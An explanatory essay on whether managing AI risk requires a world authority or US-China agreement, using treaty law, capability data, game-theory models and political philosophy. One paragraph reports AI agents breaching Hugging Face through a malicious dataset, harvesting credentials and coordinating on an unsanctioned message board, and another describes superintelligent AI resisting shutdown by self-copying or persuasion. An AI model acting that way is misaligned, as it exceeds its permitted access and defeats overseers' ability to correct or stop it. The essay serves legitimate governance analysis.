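# Global political authority and great-power agreement in the governance of AI risk

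## What does it mean to say AI risk needs a global authority or great-power agreement?

The governance of AI risk covers the laws, institutions and habits by which governments, companies and others try to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Nearly all the binding rules are national or, in the European Union, regional. But a company can train a model in one country and offer it over the internet, so that people almost anywhere can use it or be harmed by someone else's use of it. No government has authority over all of those places.

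Some people conclude that the world cannot manage AI risk without a political authority above states. More conclude that it cannot do so without an agreement among the most powerful states, now mainly the United States and China. These claims are different because an authority above states could arise by conquest, without any agreement, and an agreement between two governments does not create an authority over either of them.

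### Anarchy, sovereignty and consent

Scholars of international relations use the term "international anarchy" to mean that nobody above the states can make law for them and enforce it. Relations between states can still be orderly. Airliners land at foreign airports under shared rules, and most states keep most of their treaties. But if a firm breaks a contract in France, a French court can send bailiffs as a last resort, whereas a state that breaks a treaty faces protest, retaliation or sanctions from other states acting as they see fit.

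A sovereign state has a recognised right to rule its own territory and is generally bound only by rules it has accepted. Treaty law rests on that consent. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies the subject, obliges parties to perform a treaty in good faith and provides that a treaty creates no duties for a state that has not agreed to them. The United States never ratified the Convention, though it treats much of it as customary law. Custom, however, can bind states that signed nothing. The United Nations Security Council can also issue binding orders, though any of its five permanent members can veto them and states accepted the Council's power when they joined the UN.

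Suppose a hundred states sign a treaty banning a dangerous way of training AI. A laboratory in a state outside the treaty can lawfully continue to use it. This matters little if that state has few chips and engineers, but if it is the United States or China, the treaty has failed at its main purpose.

In theory, a world government would remove the difficulty because it would be a single political authority over all states, able to make and enforce binding law. No world government exists, but it is easy to confuse with global governance, which does. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describes global governance as a loose concept for regulation by many actors, public and private, with no hierarchy among them. Natorski also finds that hierarchy persists in AI diplomacy, where companies and civil society groups take part but states still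 set the agenda, negotiate and carry out the commitments.

Much international governance of AI already exists, but most of it is weak. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, calls the international response to AI fragmented, unevenly representative and overwhelmingly non-binding. He cites a 2024 United Nations estimate that only the seven wealthy states of the G7 had joined all seven of the most important initiatives, while a hundred others had joined none.

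### The two claims

One claim is that managing AI risk requires an authority above states. The other is that it requires agreement among the major powers, which can be a treaty, a political declaration or simply matching national policies. Such agreement does not require one law for the whole world. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that coordination can work without identical regulation, as long as someone addresses the gaps that arise when AI is developed and used across borders.

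In its strict form, claim A is rare in writing about AI. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) comes fairly close. It proposes an internationally recognised scale of AI risks, a worldwide network for tracing AI-generated content, and standard procedures for joint cross-border investigations. But its models are the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear event scale, ISO and IEC standards, and the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which all depend on states or their national bodies choosing to take part. People who say that AI "needs a global authority" often mean something similar, which is stronger global governance that still relies on voluntary participation.

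Claim B has more defenders. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a race between the United States and China towards AI that outperforms people at most mental work exposes both countries to three dangers: the rival may win, the race may start a war, and people may lose control of the systems. But they advise Washington to pursue unilateral safety measures as well as cooperative ones, so they evidently think a state can do something useful alone.

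Both are claims that something is *necessary* (the outcome cannot come about without it), not that it is *sufficient* (it would guarantee the outcome). People often confuse the two. A world government might be incompetent, or might itself want to build superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans in nearly every field) as fast as possible. A treaty between Washington and Beijing might set its limits too high, or one side might cheat, or a third country might catch up a decade later. None of this refutes either claim, because a necessary condition need not guarantee success. Showing that an agreement would help a great deal does not establish claim B either, since something can be helpful without being necessary. One workable route to safety without the supposed requirement would refute a claim of necessity.

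It also matters what the authority or agreement is supposed to be necessary for. Both claims look wrong if they mean that no progress at all is possible without it. The European Union passed a binding AI Act without waiting for the United States or China, and no world authority told it to. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence with an advisory panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) record that China, the European Union and the United States have all begun to implement measures such as safety evaluations, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. A defender of either claim could reply that such measures achieve little, and Bengio and colleagues do find the evidence of their real-world effect limited, but even a small effect would be some progress.

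The other reading is that a global authority or great-power agreement is necessary to prevent the worst outcomes, meaning a catastrophe on the scale of a pandemic or a nuclear war, or a permanent loss of control over AI. This claim is much harder to dismiss, because national law could deal with most AI harms and still fail to prevent the few that could kill millions of people.

The claim is also ambiguous about timing. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggested that international agreements may *eventually* become necessary, because the benefits of AI tempt states to regulate too lightly. Someone can accept that and still deny that such agreements were urgent in 2023, or even that they are urgent now.

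### How far the risks reach

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI by cause, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as upheaval in labour markets. For claims A and B, it is more useful to sort them by how far the harm spreads from the place where someone could have stopped it.

With many AI harms, such as a bank's model unfairly rejecting loan applicants or a hospital's software misreading scans, the people harmed, the organisation responsible and the courts are usually in one country. Chesterman argues that existing human rights norms and product liability law can deal with bias and unsafe products if governments ensure they apply. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* is more doubtful. It argues that national rules may fail even within the state that makes them, because people can access AI products from other countries, and accidents and misuse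 have effects across borders. This concern is stronger for small states dealing with large foreign suppliers than for governments that can fine a supplier or shut it out of a valuable market.

There are also reasons to keep AI rules national where possible. *What should be internationalised in AI governance?* gives four factors that push states towards international rules: harm that crosses borders, companies moving to wherever the rules are lax, governments' unequal capacity to regulate, and incompatible national standards. But it also says that cooperation is complex and costly, and that not every AI issue calls for it. Bengio and colleagues list its drawbacks as limits on sovereignty, fewer chances to experiment with different rules, and slow negotiations among countries with different values.

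Misuse that crosses borders is a harder case. Someone can use a model trained in one country to attack computers in a second while sitting in a third. A biological weapon is worse, since an engineered pathogen would not stay in the country where someone released it. Advanced AI has made that fear more concrete. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons. A state acting alone can still repair its software, stockpile vaccines and watch its own laboratories, but it cannot eliminate the source of the danger if that lies abroad.

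An incident in July 2026 showed, on a small scale, how AI systems can affect organisations beyond the company that developed them. Hugging Face, a New York company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets, reported a break-in in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. It attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents that had got in through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were behind the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated on OpenAI's premises. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* describes a multi-day hack that the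 agents coordinated on a shared message board OpenAI had not sanctioned.

So a failure inside one company became an emergency for another organisation. Both companies are subject to American law, so one government could in principle deal with the whole incident. On its own, then, the incident is poor evidence for claim A or claim B. But a national border would not have kept the agents out of a server in Frankfurt or Shenzhen, and five days of not knowing who was attacking would have been much more dangerous if the target had been a foreign defence ministry.

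Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Rendall and colleagues argue that a superintelligent system would have strong reasons to prevent a shutdown, since a shutdown would defeat almost any goal it had, and that it could spread copies of itself through the internet or talk people into leaving it running. If they are right, one country's strict rules would not protect anyone from a careless laboratory in another country. Researchers disagree about how likely loss of control is. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. They also quote a 2023 review by the researcher Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that such systems pose a large existential risk or that they pose none.

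Military escalation differs from all of these because it arises between states. Rendall and colleagues point to pressure to automate decisions about nuclear weapons. They also note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, which could leave both sides expecting to win. They doubt that a nuclear power would go to war over a rival's seemingly harmless research, but they are less sure what would happen if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. The political scientist James Fearon, whom they cite for the opposing view, thinks countermeasures could preserve nuclear deterrence even against superintelligence. Whoever is right, no state can make itself safe from war just by regulating its own companies. It can take some steps alone, such as keeping humans in charge of its launch decisions, but the danger also depends on what its rivals do and fear.

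Competition makes several of these risks worse. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, reports estimates of a 14 to 17% chance of catastrophic outcomes from competitive dynamics and from governance failures if business continues as usual. It concludes that domestic regulation might address some risks, while others may require international coordination.

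### Who counts as a major power

For claim B, a major power is a state whose refusal could defeat a worldwide rule on advanced AI. Rankings of AI strength are only indirect evidence of this blocking power, but they are the place to start. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts "notable" models, those that stand out for performance, citations or historical importance. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* collects estimates of where compute, the specialised computing power behind AI, has gone. Epoch AI also compares the capabilities of American and Chinese models on a single index.

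| Measure | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models released in 2025 | 50 | 30 | Stanford HAI |
| Share of AI compute received since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | Epoch AI |
| Position at the frontier since 2023 | every leading model | seven months behind on average | Epoch AI |

No other country comes close on these measures. South Korea had the third most models in 2025, with five, while the United Kingdom, France and Canada had one each.

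Estimates of how far Chinese AI lags depend on the measure used. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. In July, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found a newer Chinese model significantly below the most recent frontier models in hacking ability. But Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) put the best American model just 2.7% ahead in March. A gap of a few percent on a score can correspond to months of work, so these findings may conflict less than they seem to.

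The compute figures need more caution. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, and its middle estimate would be roughly a third of all Chinese compute. Epoch AI's separate *AI Chip Owners* dataset excludes smuggled chips. It also records who owns chips rather than where they are or who uses them, and American companies build data centres abroad while Chinese companies can rent capacity offshore. Domestic production does not close the gap, since Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main hope for making its own chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

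China counts as a major power despite having only a tenth of the compute because its developers are close behind American ones. If the United States stopped at some level of capability and China did not, Chinese developers would, judging by the recent record, reach that level within about a year. It might take them longer, since they would no longer have new American models to learn from and their chip supply is poor. A rule would therefore fail at once if the United States refused it, and probably after a delay if China did. Both countries also have nuclear weapons, so neither can easily force the other to comply. In both, private companies make many of the decisions that a rule would have to govern.

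Other states are harder to classify because each is strong in some respects and weak in others. Russia has a vast nuclear arsenal and a veto in the Security Council, but has built no frontier model. It could wreck an agreement on AI in nuclear command, but could hardly wreck one on training the largest models. The European Union has a rich market and binding law, but Stanford HAI counts only two notable models in all of Europe in 2025, and Epoch AI found in May 2025 that Germany and France played marginal roles in large AI computing clusters. The Union is also not a single state, and its members keep their own armies. The United Kingdom has nuclear weapons, a Security Council veto and a government institute that tests frontier models. Google DeepMind is based there but has an American owner. India has a huge population of potential users, nuclear weapons and growing diplomatic weight, which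 it showed by hosting the 2026 AI summit, but it does not lead in building frontier systems.

The chip-making states have unusual leverage because they could hold back frontier AI without building any. Stanford HAI reports that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost every leading AI chip. A Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies supply much of the memory. The Netherlands and South Korea are close partners of the United States and under steady pressure to follow its export policy, so it is unclear how freely they could refuse. Taiwan's position is the most awkward because China claims it and most governments do not recognise it as a state. An agreement on AI chips would depend on Taiwanese factories, but Taiwan might not be able to sign it.

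## Why might states acting separately fail to contain AI risk?

Governments might need an agreement, or even an authority above them, to avoid an AI catastrophe, even though it would hurt every one of them. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, offers several reasons why. How many states have to cooperate depends on which reason applies. The payoffs in the examples are invented, and different payoffs would change the exact thresholds.

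### Two powers

Suppose two powers, A and B, each choose whether to restrain their AI development or race. If both restrain, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 2, since neither gains an edge and both run more risk. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1.

| Payoffs (A, B) | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose two powers, A and B, each choose between racing and holding back. A does better by racing whatever B does. Its payoff is 4 rather than 3 if B holds back, and 2 rather than 1 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises do not solve it, because each power would gain by breaking its promise and no court could stop it from doing so.

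But powers deal with each other repeatedly, which can change the result. Suppose each one restrains until it sees the other race, and then races forever. Let δ be the value a power places on a payoff in the next round, as a fraction of the same payoff now. Permanent restraint is worth 3/(1 − δ). Cheating brings 4 now and 2 in every later round, which is worth 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good when δ is 1/2 or more. An agreement between two such powers would be self-enforcing, meaning that each prefers keeping it to cheating and facing a permanent race.

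Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. If cheating goes unseen for three rounds, the cheater collects the payoff of 4 three times before the other side reacts. Restraint then holds only if δ³ is at least 1/2, so δ must be at least about 0.79. Verification lets parties check on each other and therefore makes agreement possible between less patient governments.

But patience only helps to deter cheating if the punishment hurts the cheater. In the example, the cheater's payoff eventually drops to 2, but it may not drop that far if the first to cheat gains a lasting lead. With a later payoff of 2.5, δ has to be at least 2/3, and with 3 or more, no amount of patience is enough. A state that secretly builds extra missiles will probably find its rival building more too, whereas a state that secretly uses AI to do its AI research might pull further ahead every month. This worry has become less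 hypothetical. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. However, the seven-month average lag that Epoch AI found for Chinese models looks more like a follower keeping up than a leader pulling away.

Cooperation is easier if each power prefers joint restraint to racing alone. Swapping the two highest payoffs gives each power 4 for joint restraint and a lone racer 3. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together or desert each other to chase a hare. Each power still does better to race if the other races, but it now does better to show restraint if the other does. It should therefore show restraint if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do so. Neither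 power gains by cheating a partner that keeps its word, but either may still race if it doesn't trust the other to show restraint.

Which of these games the United States and China are in depends partly on how dangerous they think AI is. If we add to the original payoffs a probability q that a power that races loses control of its AI, leaving everyone with 0, racing against a restrained rival is worth 4(1 − q). Once q is above 25%, this is less than the 3 each gets from mutual restraint, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. If both race, with independent risks, racing is worth 2(1 − q)² to each, while dropping out as the other continues is worth 1 − q. Once q is above 50%, a power therefore does better to stop even if the other does not. Extinction surely belongs far below 0 on this scale, and if it scores −20, both thresholds fall below 5%.

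People in the field hold views on both sides of such thresholds. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) mentions a leading safety researcher at Anthropic who estimated a 10% chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade. President Trump was still calling AI fears a "hoax" that month, according to a headline in ABC News' *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026). A government that believes the danger is a hoax will see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, even if its rival sees it as a stag hunt.

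### Free riders

When more states are involved, some may hope to benefit from the others' restraint without restraining themselves. The economist Scott Barrett developed a theory of self-enforcing agreements in the 1990s, mainly to explain why environmental treaties often attract few members or achieve little.

In a model with ten identical states, each state that shows restraint loses 8 and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 3. A state that does so alone therefore has a net loss of 5. If *k* states show restraint under a treaty, each member gets 3*k* − 8 and each outsider gets 3*k*. If all ten join, each gets 22.

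That treaty would not last. A state that left would get 27, since the other nine would still gain by continuing. Members would have the same temptation to leave at every size down to four, where a member gets 4 but could leave and get 9. With three members, each gets only 1, but none would leave, because the other two would then lose 2 each by continuing, so they would give up and the state that left would get nothing. The three therefore stay in, while the seven outsiders get 9 each. In total the ten states gain 66, out of a possible 220.

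Barrett found that self-enforcing treaties attract many members mainly when full cooperation would achieve little more than states would achieve acting separately. He proposed changing states' incentives, for instance by restricting trade with non-members, as the treaty that protects the ozone layer did.

AI differs from this example because most countries have no frontier developer to restrain. Suppose that only two of the ten states do, and that each one's restraint still costs it 8 but benefits every state by 5. If both restrain their developers, each gets 2. If either stopped, the other would lose 3 by continuing and would stop too, so both have reason to continue. The other eight states get 10 each for doing nothing, which may be unfair but does no damage. Free riding becomes a serious problem only when a state outside the agreement can build dangerous AI itself. The theory therefore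 gives more reason to worry about which state will be the next to gain that ability than to seek signatures from 190 countries.

### The weakest link

In Barrett's model, every additional act of restraint helps, but loss of control may be a weakest-link problem, in which everyone's safety depends on the least careful participant.

Suppose restraint lowers each of the ten states' payoffs by 8, as before, but raises them by 30 only if all ten restrain. Full cooperation again gives each state 22, but a state that leaves now gets 0 instead of the earlier 27, so no state has an incentive to free-ride. Doubt about whether the others will comply can still ruin the arrangement, because a state that restrains while even one other does not loses 8 and gains nothing. Restraint is worthwhile only if the probability that all the others comply is at least 8/30, or about 27%.

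If nine other states act independently, each has to be about 86% likely to comply for there to be about a 26% chance that all of them do (0.86⁹ ≈ 0.26). If each were 80% likely to comply, the chance that all nine would comply is about 13%, which is too low.

| Other states whose restraint is needed | Trust required in each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 52% |
| 4 | 72% |
| 9 | 86% |

With only one other state to worry about, a government can be right to restrain itself even if it is only 27% confident that its rival will keep its word. This supports the focus on the United States and China. It also suggests that delay makes restraint harder to justify, since each new state that reaches the frontier raises the trust required in all of them. That increase assumes the states act independently. If nine states would all comply or all defect together, perhaps because they follow the same two leaders,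 27% confidence in the whole group is enough.

The pure weakest-link case probably exaggerates how little one state can achieve alone. Say each careless developer has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Two of them create a risk of 19%, and if one becomes careful the risk falls to 10%, which is a reduction of nearly half. But if each had a 90% chance, one developer's caution would only reduce the risk from 99% to 90%. The claim that preventing the worst outcomes requires great-power agreement is therefore much stronger for people who think careless development almost guarantees disaster. Someone who puts the risk at a few percent per developer should expect national action to achieve a good deal, unless a reckless country takes the careful one's place.

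### How rivals choose how careful to be

Developers decide how careful to be as well as whether to race or hold back. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how they decide on their level of care.

In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability *c* between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so more safety reduces a team's chances. When µ is large, capability mostly decides the race, but when µ is small, a team can win by choosing less safety. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards rivals. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who wins, while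 one with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than a rival's victory. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/µ = 1/*n*, which gives

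*s* = µ/(*en*), and a chance of disaster of 1 − µ/(*en*).

If µ is at least *en*, every team takes full precautions. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases in which each team knows only its own capability and in which everyone knows everyone's. With µ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
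|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In the model, less enmity between teams always reduces the danger. Having fewer teams usually does too, which is why Armstrong and colleagues favour merging projects. But extra teams reduce the danger when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

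More surprisingly, the outcome is safest in every row when teams don't know where they stand, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. When everyone knows everything, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. Seeing more made restraint easier in the repeated game, but there each power learns whether the other is keeping its promise, while here the teams learn how close the race is. Real inspectors might well reveal both kinds of information.

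The model is very simple, with one race, one winner and no regulator, and it treats safety purely as a handicap. A commenter in *ai arms race*, a discussion of the paper on the web forum LessWrong, objected that developers need at least some kinds of safety for their AI to be effective in the real world, and suggested adding a government regulator. The objection is strong for everyday reliability, which customers notice and pay for, but weaker for rare disasters, since a system could be profitable for years before causing one.

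### The slowdowns of September 2026

These models can be compared with how the leading American companies behaved over one month. Early in September, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, told staff that the company was open to slowing down, potentially alongside other laboratories, according to The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026). Days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, accusing both it and OpenAI of racing. On 12 September Amodei published the essay calling for a slower pace, and the four biggest laboratories endorsed the idea in a span of nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

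Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, regardless of what others did. Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for legislation or an exemption from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors (Constantin, *Sam Altman*, 2026). OpenAI now wrote safety cases, or explicit arguments that a system is safe, before training runs that it expected to increase capability significantly. Altman also accepted that putting safety first would mean giving something up (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development*, 2026).

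In a strict prisoner's dilemma, neither company would have done any of this alone. Still, they gave up fairly little by acting alone. Evaluators and safety cases take staff time, but a developer can adopt both and stay in front. Amodei left the harder part, an actual limit on speed, to the steps that need other companies and governments. This is roughly what one would expect from competitors who would each slow down only if the others did. The rapid agreement looks more like a stag hunt, with several firms waiting for somebody to go first, though a firm gives up almost nothing by endorsing a slower pace. Ten days later, ABC News noted that both companies were still advancing their own technology.

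Amodei's sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), more directly challenges the idea that safety is only a handicap. He describes a "race to the top", in which good practices help a company recruit and rivals then copy them. Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice led them to choose Anthropic, and Amodei says those companies almost always become more interested in it. He has an obvious stake in this account, and he concedes that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom.

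Both men cited competitive pressure. Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", as ABC News reported. Amodei saw China as the binding limit, arguing that companies in democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party (Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*). Armstrong and colleagues derived almost exactly this result for a race in which everyone knows everyone's capability. When *e* = 1, the leader can maintain a level of safety equal to its lead.

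Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two, if developers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. A seven-month lead over China is too short to provide that time, so the United States would have to lengthen its lead or get China to slow down too. Amodei wants to try both. His essay urged Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them.

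In the model these aims conflict. Chip controls may increase the lead, but if they also increase enmity, the leader has to divide the larger lead by a larger *e*. The early reaction was hostile. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) quotes China's commerce ministry calling the essay proof that America sought "technological hegemony", and several Chinese researchers complained that Amodei wanted cooperation and containment at once. The foreign ministry called his warning about Chinese AI "fearmongering" (NPR, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). Beijing was objecting to chip controls long before September, so the essay may have changed little.

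On 6 December Amodei applied the same reasoning to a full pause. He wrote that American industry should not pause unless China did too, and that the chance of China joining was "very low", though it was worth trying (AsiaOne, *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does*, 2026). If "very low" means less than 27%, the weakest-link example leads to the same conclusion.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) quotes Amodei's argument that slowing AI development from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up "relatively little strategic advantage" and might greatly improve safety. In the two-power game, a modest limit shrinks the gain from cheating, so even less patient governments could keep to it. This is plausible while progress is steady. If AI is rapidly improving itself, a small difference in speed could soon become a large difference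 in capability, which would make cheating tempting again.

### Is there really a race?

Some critics reject the whole idea of an AI race. Bauschard, an education writer, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what the two countries are racing towards. One might have the best model for mathematics while the other has more AI in its factories. A lead matters if it lets one side do something specific that the other cannot resist, such as disabling the other's weapons through a cyberattack, and a higher leaderboard rank does not show that. Drones also require minerals, factories and trained crews as well as AI. Bauschard also thinks Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control and then assuming that China's AI would obey the Chinese state.

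In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that there is a race to the bottom but describes it as a commercial race among a few lightly regulated companies seeking customers and investors. He points out that Anthropic was winning this race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Competition with China can also be a convenient excuse to avoid regulation, and according to The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026), the AI industry has used it that way for years.

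These criticisms weaken the case for the assumption in *Racing to the Precipice* that AI is a single contest with a finish line. If a lead brings only a temporary advantage in some fields, other states can punish a cheater, and the repeated game describes the situation better.

The main reply is that governments that believe they are in a race act on the payoffs they expect, even if those expectations are wrong. Trump said in September that whoever wins with AI wins. According to *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a report in the Chinese state-run *Global Times*, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that America would lose its edge over China under a moratorium, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also stressed staying ahead. Mistaken beliefs may be easier to change than real conflicts of interest, but a government that doubts there is a race still has to deal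 with a rival that believes in it. Bauschard adds that Beijing might see a huge American lead as a threat and act before it became permanent.

AI companies also compete across borders. One of the Chinese researchers whom Stan cites pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models, presumably to cast doubt on Amodei's motives. But if Chinese models are taking customers from American companies, rules that slow only those companies will drive more customers away. On Karpf's account, the US government still has more room to act alone than Amodei's talk of China might suggest, because much of the pressure on each American laboratory comes from other American laboratories. One American law could slow them all together without China's agreement, for roughly as long as the American lead over China lasts.

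## Would a world government solve the problem, and could one arise?

A world government could slow AI laboratories everywhere, as an American law could slow those in the United States, and no developer could then cite a foreign rival as a reason to hurry. The idea that people need a common ruler to be safe from one another is much older than AI, and so are most of the objections to applying it to the whole world.

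### Hobbes and Kant

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people without a government would be dangerously equal, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting in secret or joining with others. Nobody is strong enough to be safe, so even people who want peace have reason to strike first. Promises don't help if nobody enforces them. Everyone therefore does better to obey a common power that can punish anyone who breaks the peace.

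Hobbes saw that kings were in a similar position and compared them to gladiators pointing their weapons at each other. But the kings' subjects could still farm and trade, so he did not think the lack of a ruler over kings caused the same misery. In *Why a World State Is Inevitable*, the political scientist Alexander Wendt (2003) gives a second reason for the difference: a state is much harder to kill than a person.

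Nuclear missiles changed that. Wendt cites the scholar Daniel Deudney, who compares states before nuclear weapons to billiard balls and states since then to eggs. If states are now as fragile as people, Hobbes's argument should apply to them too. Wendt also reports two replies by the philosopher Gregory Kavka. First, a state that starts a nuclear war can expect to be destroyed in it, so deterrence makes life among nuclear powers bearable. Second, Hobbes was explaining why people should obey a government that already exists, and creating one is harder, because whoever disarms first is at the mercy of the others until the common power is in place. Deterrence is little help against loss of control over AI, which nobody would intend, but the difficulty of disarming first remains.

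Kant, in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), wanted a federation of free states that kept their sovereignty. He feared that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, so that a universal monarchy would become a soulless despotism and then collapse into anarchy. He hoped that peace would come from a balance between vigorous competitors rather than from a despotism that weakened them all "on the graveyard of freedom". He also doubted that states would ever give up their sovereignty. Wendt reads him as treating the federation as second best, and notes that an earlier essay seemed to favour giving it powers of enforcement. Without such powers, a federation could not stop a member that decided to race for superintelligence.

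### The one-world movement and Wendt's world state

After Hiroshima, many people thought the atomic bomb had made a world government necessary. Albert Einstein proposed in November 1945 that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union should found one and entrust it with the secret of the bomb. He admitted fearing its tyranny, but he feared another war more. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted an international authority with a monopoly on serious weapons, and for a few years was willing to threaten the Soviet Union with war to get it. World government became a goal of mass movements (Straus, 2025, *AI will create a World Government*), but few people ever saw it as a practical near-term prospect. Even the Baruch Plan, a narrower American proposal for international control of nuclear energy, failed.

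Wendt revived the idea as a prediction. He defines a world state as a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. It would not need a single army or a president, and he thinks a completed European Union extended to the whole planet would qualify.

Wendt argues that two forces push states towards a world state. The first is that people and groups want others to recognise them as having rights, and will fight for that recognition. The second is that states that cannot trust each other develop ever more destructive weapons, which makes the fighting harder to bear. States therefore come to recognise each other's sovereignty, then give up war among themselves, and then promise to defend each other. Wendt calls the move from there to a world state the most difficult step in his argument. He thinks mutual defence is unstable because any member can leave and rearm, and because the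 weak have rights only as long as the strong choose to respect them. Great powers have the least to gain from a world state, but Wendt expects smaller states and groups with increasingly dangerous weapons to wear down their resistance.

As evidence, Wendt cites an estimate that the world had 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC and has fewer than 200 today. But the number of states rose in the twentieth century as empires broke up. Wendt replies that peoples have to win recognition before they can freely join something larger. This may be true, but if both mergers and break-ups count as progress, it is hard to see what evidence would refute him. Shannon (2005) objects in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project* that the prediction neglects human agency. Constructivism, Wendt's school of thought, holds that states can remake their relations for better or worse, which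 is difficult to reconcile with a world state being inevitable.

Wendt's mechanism may not work for AI, because it depends on dangerous technology spreading to the weak, and most AI compute is in the United States. He also guessed in 2003 that a world state would emerge within 100 years, which could be too late if AI becomes dangerous in the 2030s.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) introduced the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its territory. The term is broader than world government. It covers a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that nobody could resist, and even a moral code that everybody followed and enforced on everybody else. Every singleton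 could solve global coordination problems such as arms races, whether or not it was good in other ways. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that one would eventually form.

Bostrom argues in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that civilisation may need something like a world government. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Nuclear weapons turned out to need materials that are hard to make, but Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

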